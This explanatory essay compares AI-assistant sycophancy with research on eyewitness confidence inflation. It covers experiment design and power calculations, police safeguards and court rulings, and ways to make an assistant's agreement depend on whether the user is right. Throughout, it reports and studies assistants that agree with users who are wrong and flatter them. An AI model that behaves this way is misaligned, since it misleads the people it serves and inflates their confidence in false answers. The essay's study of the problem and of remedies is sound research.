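Here P is the probability for one right and one wrong answer picked at random. If everyone's confidence rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same unless people reach the top of the scale.

Bell and colleagues published the counts needed for this calculation for people who picked someone from a lineup. With confidence sorted into low, moderate and high, the AUC was about 0.65 after the message that most people disagreed and 0.62 after the message that most people agreed. The difference is modest because the messages mainly reduced the contrast between right and wrong picks at high confidence and hardly changed it at the boundary between low and moderate confidence. The AUCs are based on more than 3,800 picks, but a difference of 0.03 could still be due to chance.

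Finally, researchers can test whether agreement affects right and wrong answers differently, which statisticians call an interaction:

confidence = a + b₁ × agreement + b₂ × right + b₃ × agreement × right

*Agreement* is 1 if the assistant agreed with the user and 0 if it replied neutrally, and *right* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Agreement raises confidence in wrong answers by b₁ points and in right answers by b₁ + b₃. For example, if b₁ is 20 and b₃ is −12, confidence rises by 20 points for wrong answers and 8 for right ones. b₃ can also be negative because people who are already confident have little room to become more so, so researchers should interpret it together with the AUC.

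### How many people the test needs

The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the conventional 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a d of 0.8 requires about 25 people per group, a d of 0.24 about 270, and a d of 0.12 about 1,090. An experiment large enough to detect the witness effect could therefore easily miss the effects researchers have found with chatbots.

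Testing for an interaction requires many more people because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. With one answer per person, the test requires about 31.4/d² people in each of four groups, where d is now the difference between the two rises. Suppose agreement raises confidence by 0.8 standard deviations among people who are wrong and by 0.4 among people who are right. Detecting that 0.4 difference takes about 196 people in each group, or 784 in total, compared with 50 in total to detect the rise of 0.8 alone. If the rises are 0.24 and 0.12, the interaction test requires about 8,700 people in total.

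This explains why the eyewitness evidence on discrimination is less settled than the evidence on inflation. In the cross-examination experiment, mistaken witnesses' certainty rose about 7 points more than accurate witnesses' did, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a difference that size would have required about 1,000 witnesses, and the experiment had 128.

Asking each person 20 questions makes the test practical, because each participant gives about ten right and ten wrong answers, and averaging them removes much of the random error. Detecting a difference of 0.12 would require about 220 people per group if everyone responded to agreement in the same way. Responses surely vary, so 300 per group would be safer.

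More questions also make each person's AUC more reliable. Maier and colleagues calculated it from six questions and had to exclude 127 of the 283 people who had practised fractions alone or with the ordinary assistant, because an AUC requires at least one right and one wrong answer. The average AUC was 0.75 for those who had practised alone and 0.70 for those who had used the assistant, with standard deviations of about 0.3, and the difference was not significant. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 with such a short test would take about 530 people with a usable AUC per group, which would mean recruiting roughly 960 per group.

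The full experiment would need about 5,400 people, with two labels, two testing times and the extra groups who don't state their initial confidence. A team could start with about 1,200 people and compare unconditional agreement from an AI with a neutral reply from an AI, which is the central comparison, testing both immediately and after a week.

The test needs fewer judges if the effect is large. In the first eyewitness experiment of this kind, evaluators believed accurate witnesses 34 percentage points more often than mistaken ones, and confirming feedback removed that difference. To detect a reduction half that large, 17 points, about 250 judges would each need to watch videos of four users, one who was right and one who was wrong from each of the two reply groups. The videos should come from hundreds of users, so that a few unusually persuasive people don't determine the result.

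### What different results would mean

The comparison with eyewitnesses would be well supported if, relative to a neutral reply, unconditional agreement from an AI made users remember having been surer than they were, made their current confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well, and made it harder for judges to tell who was right. If the memory error were close to one standard deviation, the effect would also be as large as in eyewitnesses.

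If users' current confidence rose but they still remembered their initial confidence correctly, the comparison with eyewitnesses would be weaker. Their listeners could still be misled, since they would hear only how sure the users are now. If confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers, agreement would have damaged users' calibration but not how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

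The comparison would also be weaker if truth-dependent replies made people much surer but unconditional agreement did not. That would suggest that users notice when an assistant agrees with everything and discount its agreement.

To refute the comparison, the estimates would have to be precise enough to rule out all but small effects, not just fall short of statistical significance. For example, they might have to exclude a memory error above 0.2 standard deviations or a fall in AUC of more than 0.03. The same words would also have to inflate remembered confidence when participants thought a person had written them. If the words had no effect whether participants thought they came from an AI or a person, the factual questions might be the reason, because people may remember their certainty about a fact better than their certainty about a face. Researchers could check this by giving some participants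 a lineup and telling them, "Good, you identified the suspect."

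## Ways to protect confidence from feedback

An officer can write down how confident a witness is before anyone comments on her choice, so that later feedback can't change the record of how sure she was at the time. An AI user could likewise write down her confidence in an answer before seeing the assistant's response. Other safeguards keep misleading feedback from reaching people or make the feedback more informative.

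### Recording a witness's confidence

In slides from the National Academies, researchers advise police to document how certain a witness is, how good her view was, how much attention she paid and how willing she is to testify, all at the time of the identification and before any feedback. Eyewitness researchers also recommend recording the whole procedure on video, which captures a long pause or a doubtful tone that a numerical confidence rating would not show.

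A record of the witness's initial confidence remains useful even if that confidence later rises. In the invented example of 100 accurate and 100 mistaken witnesses, high confidence was seven times as common among the accurate witnesses as among the mistaken ones before feedback, but only 1.7 times as common afterwards. A court that has the original statements can still use the earlier ratio, even though 135 of the 200 witnesses now sound sure.

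Recording a witness's confidence before feedback doesn't reliably stop the feedback from raising it. In one experiment, private reflection before feedback removed most of the feedback's effect, but the "earwitnesses" who stated their certainty first still gave inflated reports a week later. Attempts to undo the effect afterwards don't work either, according to the National Academies slides. A witness may therefore sincerely report inflated confidence in court, and a lawyer will have to show the jury the witness's earlier statement.

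The record also has to be exact. In a New Jersey robbery case, the victim picked a photograph and reported being 80% certain. The detective did not record the identification electronically and apparently did not write down the victim's exact words. In a 2020 decision published by New Jersey Courts, the judges ordered a hearing on the identification for that reason. A detective's later memory of "80%" is a poor substitute, because what he has since learned about the case could influence it too.

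Police can take a statement of a witness's initial confidence in a few minutes. The statement may weaken a prosecution, for example if a witness who is now certain was only 60% confident at first, but in that situation the case was already weaker than it looked.

### Officers who do not know the suspect

In blind administration, the officer running a lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and so can't steer the witness or confirm her choice. The National Academies slides add that the officer should tell the witness he doesn't know. If he then says "good" out of politeness, she has no reason to take it as evidence that she chose correctly.

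The safeguard fails if people who know who the suspect is can step in. In 2003 James Womble, who had seen a stranger take part in a fatal robbery in New Jersey, looked at photographs with a detective who was not one of the main investigators. He narrowed them down to two but could not decide between them. The two investigating officers then intervened and encouraged him, saying "do what you have to do and we'll be out of here". Womble picked Larry Henderson. By the pretrial hearing he showed no doubts, although he testified that he had felt an officer nudging him.

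Blind administration requires a second officer, which a small police department may not have. Where blind administration is impractical, the Minnesota Statutes' *Eyewitness Identification Policies Required* allows the investigator to run a photo lineup himself if he can't see which photograph the witness is looking at. This should keep him from steering her choice, but it protects her confidence less. Once she tells him which photograph she chose, he can work out whether it shows the suspect and react. He would need to record her confidence before he finds out.

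### The rulings in New Jersey and Oregon

For decades, American judges applied a test that the US Supreme Court set out in 1977. A judge first asked whether the police had been too suggestive in obtaining an eyewitness's identification. Even if they had, the judge could admit the identification if other factors made it seem reliable, including the witness's certainty, view and attention. But feedback inflates witnesses' reports of all three, so improper conduct by the police could make the identification look reliable enough to admit.

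*State v. Larry R. Henderson* (2011) replaced this test in New Jersey. The state's Supreme Court had appointed a retired judge to examine the science, and he heard seven experts and reviewed hundreds of studies. Under the new procedure, a defendant who has some evidence of suggestion can get a pretrial hearing. The prosecution must then offer proof that the identification is reliable, and the judge considers everything that may have affected it, from the officer's comments to the lighting. To have the identification excluded, the defendant must show a very substantial likelihood that it was mistaken.

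The court refused to exclude identifications automatically whenever an officer makes a mistake, since this would sometimes keep reliable evidence from the jury. It expected most identifications to reach jurors, with fuller instructions from the judge about what can distort them. The judge can explain that feedback inflates confidence in general, but jurors need the original statement to tell how much it inflated this witness's confidence.

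Oregon's Supreme Court went further in 2012. It said confirming feedback has the "potential to increase the appearance of reliability without increasing reliability itself". The Innocence Project's *Oregon Supreme Court Establishes New Procedures* explains that the defendant had the initial burden of proof under the state's old rule. According to Willamette University's *State v. Lawson* (2012), a summary of the ruling, the prosecution must now show that the witness has personal knowledge of the facts and that the identification came from the witness's own perceptions. Because the prosecution now has this burden, police have a stronger reason to keep good records.

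Feedback can also reach a witness long after the lineup. In 2024, Criminal Legal News reported that New Jersey's Supreme Court had extended the Henderson safeguards to sessions where prosecutors prepare witnesses for trial.

### How widely police use these safeguards

US states have adopted these protections unevenly. *Nebraska Latest State to Achieve Eyewitness Identification Reform* (Lurie-Moroni, 2016) reports that 18 states had reformed their identification procedures by August 2016, through legislation, court rules or widespread voluntary change. The Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in California* reports that California has required both blind (or "blinded") administration and confidence statements since 2020. Indiana's first eyewitness identification reform law, passed in May 2025, requires police to record the witness's confidence but does not require blind administration.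 Sanford (2025) criticises this omission in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*. An Indiana officer can therefore know who the suspect is and react to the witness's choice before asking how sure she is.

In a recent nationwide survey published by the National Institute of Justice, 72% of police agencies collected confidence statements at showups, down from 85% in 2013. At a showup, police present a single person to the witness, often soon after the crime. There are no fillers to reveal a bad guess, so every mistaken identification falls on a suspect. This makes the witness's initial confidence especially valuable. Many agencies in the survey were also unaware of key research findings.

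### Writing down an answer before asking an AI

Each police safeguard has a rough equivalent for people who consult an AI, but researchers have tested these equivalents only in part.

| Police practice | Equivalent for an AI user | Evidence from AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Record confidence before feedback | Write down an answer and a confidence before asking | Effects on reliance tested, but apparently not effects on memory of initial confidence |
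| Use an officer who doesn't know the suspect | Ask without revealing one's own answer | Tested on models, but apparently not on users' confidence |
| Tell the witness that the officer doesn't know | Tell the user whether the assistant saw their answer | Apparently untested |
| Keep investigators away from the lineup | Use a new conversation with no stored information about the user's view | Apparently untested |

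The man with the home office could write "deductible, 60%" before he opens the chatbot. When his wife asks about it that evening, he can tell her how sure he was before using the chatbot and how sure he is now. If the chatbot only agreed with him and gave no reason, she can decide how much weight to give the change.

People may need such a note because they are poor at separating their own contribution from an AI's. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people tried to remember whether ideas had come from them or from an AI. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had worked without AI, and barely matched it when they had used AI for only part of the work. The experiment tested memory of who produced an idea, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people remember how sure they were.

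A note also shows whether a user has relied on the AI. Without one, if her final answer matches the AI's, she may have followed it or already held that view. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers therefore record people's first answers and count how often they switch to the AI's.

Experiments reviewed in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) suggest that people who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's recommendation follow its mistakes less often. People who see the recommendation first are faster and more confident. But experts who answered first made less use of the AI's advice when it was more accurate than they were. Committing to an answer can make people reluctant to change it, even with good reason.

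Answering first also lets people notice that they don't know. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped participants from withholding judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them ask the AI less often, answer more accurately and withhold judgment somewhat more, but still far less than people without AI. One possible reason is that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough. A user who has already written "no idea" at least has a reminder that any later certainty came from the AI.

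But answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't keep people's later confidence independent of the AI. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence still drifted from its initial level towards the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) provides more relevant evidence about agreement. Clinicians looked for abnormalities in medical images, and some saw the AI's findings from the start while others made their own assessment first.

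When the AI had also flagged an abnormality that a clinician found, clinicians who saw the AI's findings from the start rated it 89% likely on average, and those who had assessed the image first rated it 90% likely. When the AI had not flagged it, the averages were 75% and 77%. Clinicians were therefore more confident when the AI agreed, by 14 points in the first group and 13 in the second. Some of that difference may be because the AI flagged the more obvious abnormalities, but there is no sign that assessing the image first reduced the effect of agreement on clinicians' final confidence.

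As in police work, the strongest reason for writing an answer first is therefore that it preserves a confidence rating the AI's reply can't have influenced, even if confidence still rises afterward.

### Asking without revealing one's own answer

A user can also withhold his own answer from the assistant, so that it is like the officer who doesn't know which person in the lineup is the suspect. Instead of asking "I can deduct my home office, can't I?", the man could ask what the rules are for someone in his situation. The assistant then has no answer to agree with, and he can check whether its answer matches his own.

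In Liu and colleagues' tests of Chinese models, a model's agreement with the user was more informative when he hadn't told it his opinion. For the model with the largest difference, agreement should raise a user's confidence from 60% to 84% if he withheld his opinion, and to 78% if he shared it. Withholding an opinion can therefore justify more confidence as well as prevent unjustified confidence.

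No published experiment seems to have tested whether hiding a user's answer from an assistant makes the user's confidence more informative. The number game comes closest, since players found the rule most often with the chatbot that ignored their guesses. But that chatbot's examples always followed the real rule, whereas an ordinary assistant may be wrong even when it doesn't know what the user thinks.

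Even when the user doesn't state a view, the assistant may have stored it from an earlier conversation, or the user may reveal it by mentioning only the facts that support it. If the user does hide their answer, the assistant also can't explain exactly where they went wrong. The user can get both an independent answer and a specific correction by asking a neutral question first and revealing their own answer afterwards.

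### A doctor's second opinion

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with a cough and chest pain has pneumonia, though it might be a blood clot in the lung. She writes down "pneumonia, 70%", then gives an AI assistant all the symptoms and test results and asks for the most likely diagnosis without mentioning her own.

Her hospital has tested the assistant on old cases (the figures here are invented). When the assistant wasn't told the doctors' first diagnosis, it gave the same diagnosis in 80% of the cases where they were right and 30% of the cases where they were wrong. When it was told, it agreed with 90% of the right diagnoses and 60% of the wrong ones.

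| | Diagnosis hidden | Diagnosis revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Her confidence should be, if the assistant agrees | 86% | 78% |
| Her confidence should be, if the assistant disagrees | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong diagnoses it would challenge, per 100 such cases | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Right diagnoses it would challenge, per 100 such cases | 14 of 70 | 7 of 70 |

Hiding the diagnosis exposes nine more mistakes in every 100 cases but also causes seven more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means one extra scan and a missed clot can kill, but it might not be if the extra test were dangerous and the mistakes were minor.

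If the assistant agrees, she records both her confidence before its answer, 70%, and her confidence after it, 86%. A colleague who consults the same assistant should start from 70%. If he started from 86% and raised his confidence again because the assistant said pneumonia, he would reach 94% by counting one opinion twice.

The doctor must also give the assistant a fair account of the case. If she lists only the findings that made her think of pneumonia, the assistant will probably suggest pneumonia too, even if she never mentions it.

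### Learning whether answers were right

The hospital in this example knows how far to trust its assistant because it has learned the outcomes of old cases. Unlike an officer's remark, this outcome feedback depends on the truth.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn an assistant's reliability without it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that argued for answers the researchers had chosen. The AI was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

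Participants learned the right answer after each discussion in the first experiment but not in the second. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned this feedback at random. It also compared discussions to a hint that only stated that a given answer was correct. The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Learned the right answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
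|---|---|---|---|
| First, discussion | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second, discussion | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, discussion | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, discussion | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third, bare hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third, bare hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Participants who never learned the right answers followed an AI that had always been wrong about as often as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). In the second experiment, people rated the misleading AI as wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one, but still relied on it. All participants had read beforehand that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The experiments had no group without this warning, so they don't measure its effect, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop people from relying on the misleading AI.

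Outcome feedback can make people easier to mislead, which the overall result may not show. In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that the participant had already answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among people whose AI had been right four times, 67% of those who had received feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. They had learned from the feedback that the AI was reliable, but they couldn't use it to tell that the AI was wrong this time. People could likewise come to trust an assistant that is right about easy questions and then be misled by it on a hard one.

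Because the AI always disagreed on the fifth question, these experiments measure persuasion, not whether outcome feedback stops an assistant's agreement from inflating confidence. But Jones and colleagues describe earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung that suggests why agreement could be a problem without outcome feedback. Participants judged advisers partly by whether the advisers confidently agreed with them. This is sensible if people are usually right and advisers form their own opinions, since good advisers will then tend to agree with them. But a sycophantic assistant would also be judged favorably, whether or not its advice was accurate.

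In another experiment on outcome feedback, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. For each pair, participants chose the human text and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who learned the answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups (4.2 and 4.3).

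Without feedback, people were less accurate when they felt surer. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of confidence went with about 13% lower odds of being right, and people who gave the highest rating were right less than half the time. With feedback, each extra point went with about 9% higher odds, but this increase was not statistically significant. Feedback seems to have removed the negative link between confidence and accuracy, since the difference between the two published estimates is probably too large to be due to chance, but the evidence is too weak to say that it restored a positive link.

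Milička and colleagues suggest that many people began with mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as that its style is rigid. Someone with a false rule can be most confident when that rule makes her wrong. A few participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, but nobody in the feedback group was, presumably because they had abandoned rules that failed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence drifted less towards the AI's when they received real-time feedback.

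Most people who consult an assistant don't learn the right answer so quickly. Jones and colleagues point out that people ask AI mainly about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot its errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application may have little to do with the advice behind it. A quarrel or a political question may never have a clear outcome.

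Even a user who keeps records will learn only slowly how often the assistant agrees with his mistakes. If he logs 50 answers, later finds that ten were wrong, and sees that the assistant had agreed with five of those ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A hospital or company can get a useful estimate much sooner by pooling many users' records. Users should still write down their confidence before they learn the outcome, since knowing that they were right could also make them remember having been surer.

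### Making agreement depend on the truth

The other approach is to change the assistant so that it agrees more often with users who are right than with users who are wrong. Reducing agreement overall is not enough, because an assistant that objects to everything is as uninformative as one that agrees with everything. In both cases the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning the assistant's response is equally likely whether the user is right or wrong.

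Instructing an assistant to be more critical may not increase this difference. Suppose the instruction reduces the agreement rates in the earlier illustration from 95% to 60% for users who are right and from 80% to 50% for users who are wrong. The assistant's agreement is then almost exactly as informative as before, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but its disagreement is much less informative. A user who starts at 60% confidence should fall to only 55% when this assistant disagrees, but should have fallen to 27% on the rare occasions when the agreeable version disagreed. The instruction would therefore make the assistant less useful, even though it would seem less sycophantic.

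Instructions that mention accuracy are more promising. When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, it ended with the right answer much more often under pressure. This version also lowered people's confidence more often, but only in discussions of policy proposals that had no right answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the people who lost confidence were the ones who should have. A developer could find out by giving the same instruction to an assistant that answers factual questions and comparing users who start out right with users who start out wrong.

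Training could serve the same aim without users having to write instructions. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes one method. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detects signs of sycophancy, which training then penalises. The paper presents this as a way to reduce behaviour that ordinary training from human ratings does not discourage enough.

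A penalty of this kind has to target false agreement directly, because praise and agreement can vary separately and penalising praise could leave false agreement untouched. Vennemeyer and colleagues could distinguish correct from false agreement inside a model, which suggests that a penalty could in principle apply only to false agreement. The training examples also need to include mistaken users, or the model may learn to confirm every answer, as in the experiment on greatest common divisors.

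An assistant can also say how sure it is. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists numerical and verbal indications of certainty among the main remedies for over-reliance, alongside explanations and methods that make users weigh the evidence themselves. Stating uncertainty could be especially useful against sycophancy, because a model gives in to users most readily when it is unsure. A reply such as "I agree, but I'd only put it at 60%" would then show users which agreement to trust least. But people tend to adopt an AI's level of confidence, so a figure that is too high could do harm. The assistant would also need to choose its figure before it learns the user's view, or the figure could be sycophantic too.

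*From Evidence to Decision* explores a more radical design, "evaluative AI", in which the assistant helps people weigh the evidence for and against each possible answer without giving a verdict. This removes the confirming remark, but the assistant still chooses which evidence to present, and the number game showed how much a convenient choice of examples can mislead. The assistant would have to search as hard for evidence against the user's favourite answer as for evidence supporting it.

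### What users will accept

Developers have a commercial reason to keep assistants agreeable, because people like agreement. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the experiments on personal conflicts, Lee (2026) notes that people trusted the agreeable chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Lee contrasts it with a friend who hears the whole story and then says that you may have crossed the line. This is unpleasant to hear, but it may lead to an apology the next day. In Naveed and Fain's study, people likewise trusted the objective assistant less than the default one.

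Too much agreement can also lose users' approval. LaMontagne recounts in *AI Sycophancy* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that it supported almost anything they said. She quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT's "default personality deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". Some developers now let users choose among personalities.

An assistant can make its agreement depend more on whether users are right without contradicting most of them. Suppose 60 of every 100 users are right. An assistant that agrees with 95% of the right users and 80% of the wrong ones will contradict 11 users, 8 of whom are wrong. One that agrees with 90% of the right users and 40% of the wrong ones will contradict 30, 24 of whom are wrong. The second assistant would therefore contradict 19 more users and correct 16 more mistakes. An assistant that always objects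 would contradict all 100, including the 60 who are right.

A kind tone might make those corrections easier to accept. Researchers at MIT distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They have begun an experiment that varies the two separately and measures the quality of people's decisions, but LaMontagne reports no results yet. They think a nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement that would annoy an experienced manager. In the experiments on personal conflicts, a warm tone did not make people feel more in the right, so encouragement may do little harm as long as the verdict stays the same.

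Outsiders can't easily check whether developers are getting this balance right. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne that companies disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy in their leading models. Companies could start by publishing, for common kinds of factual question, how often each model agrees with users who are right and how often with users who are wrong.
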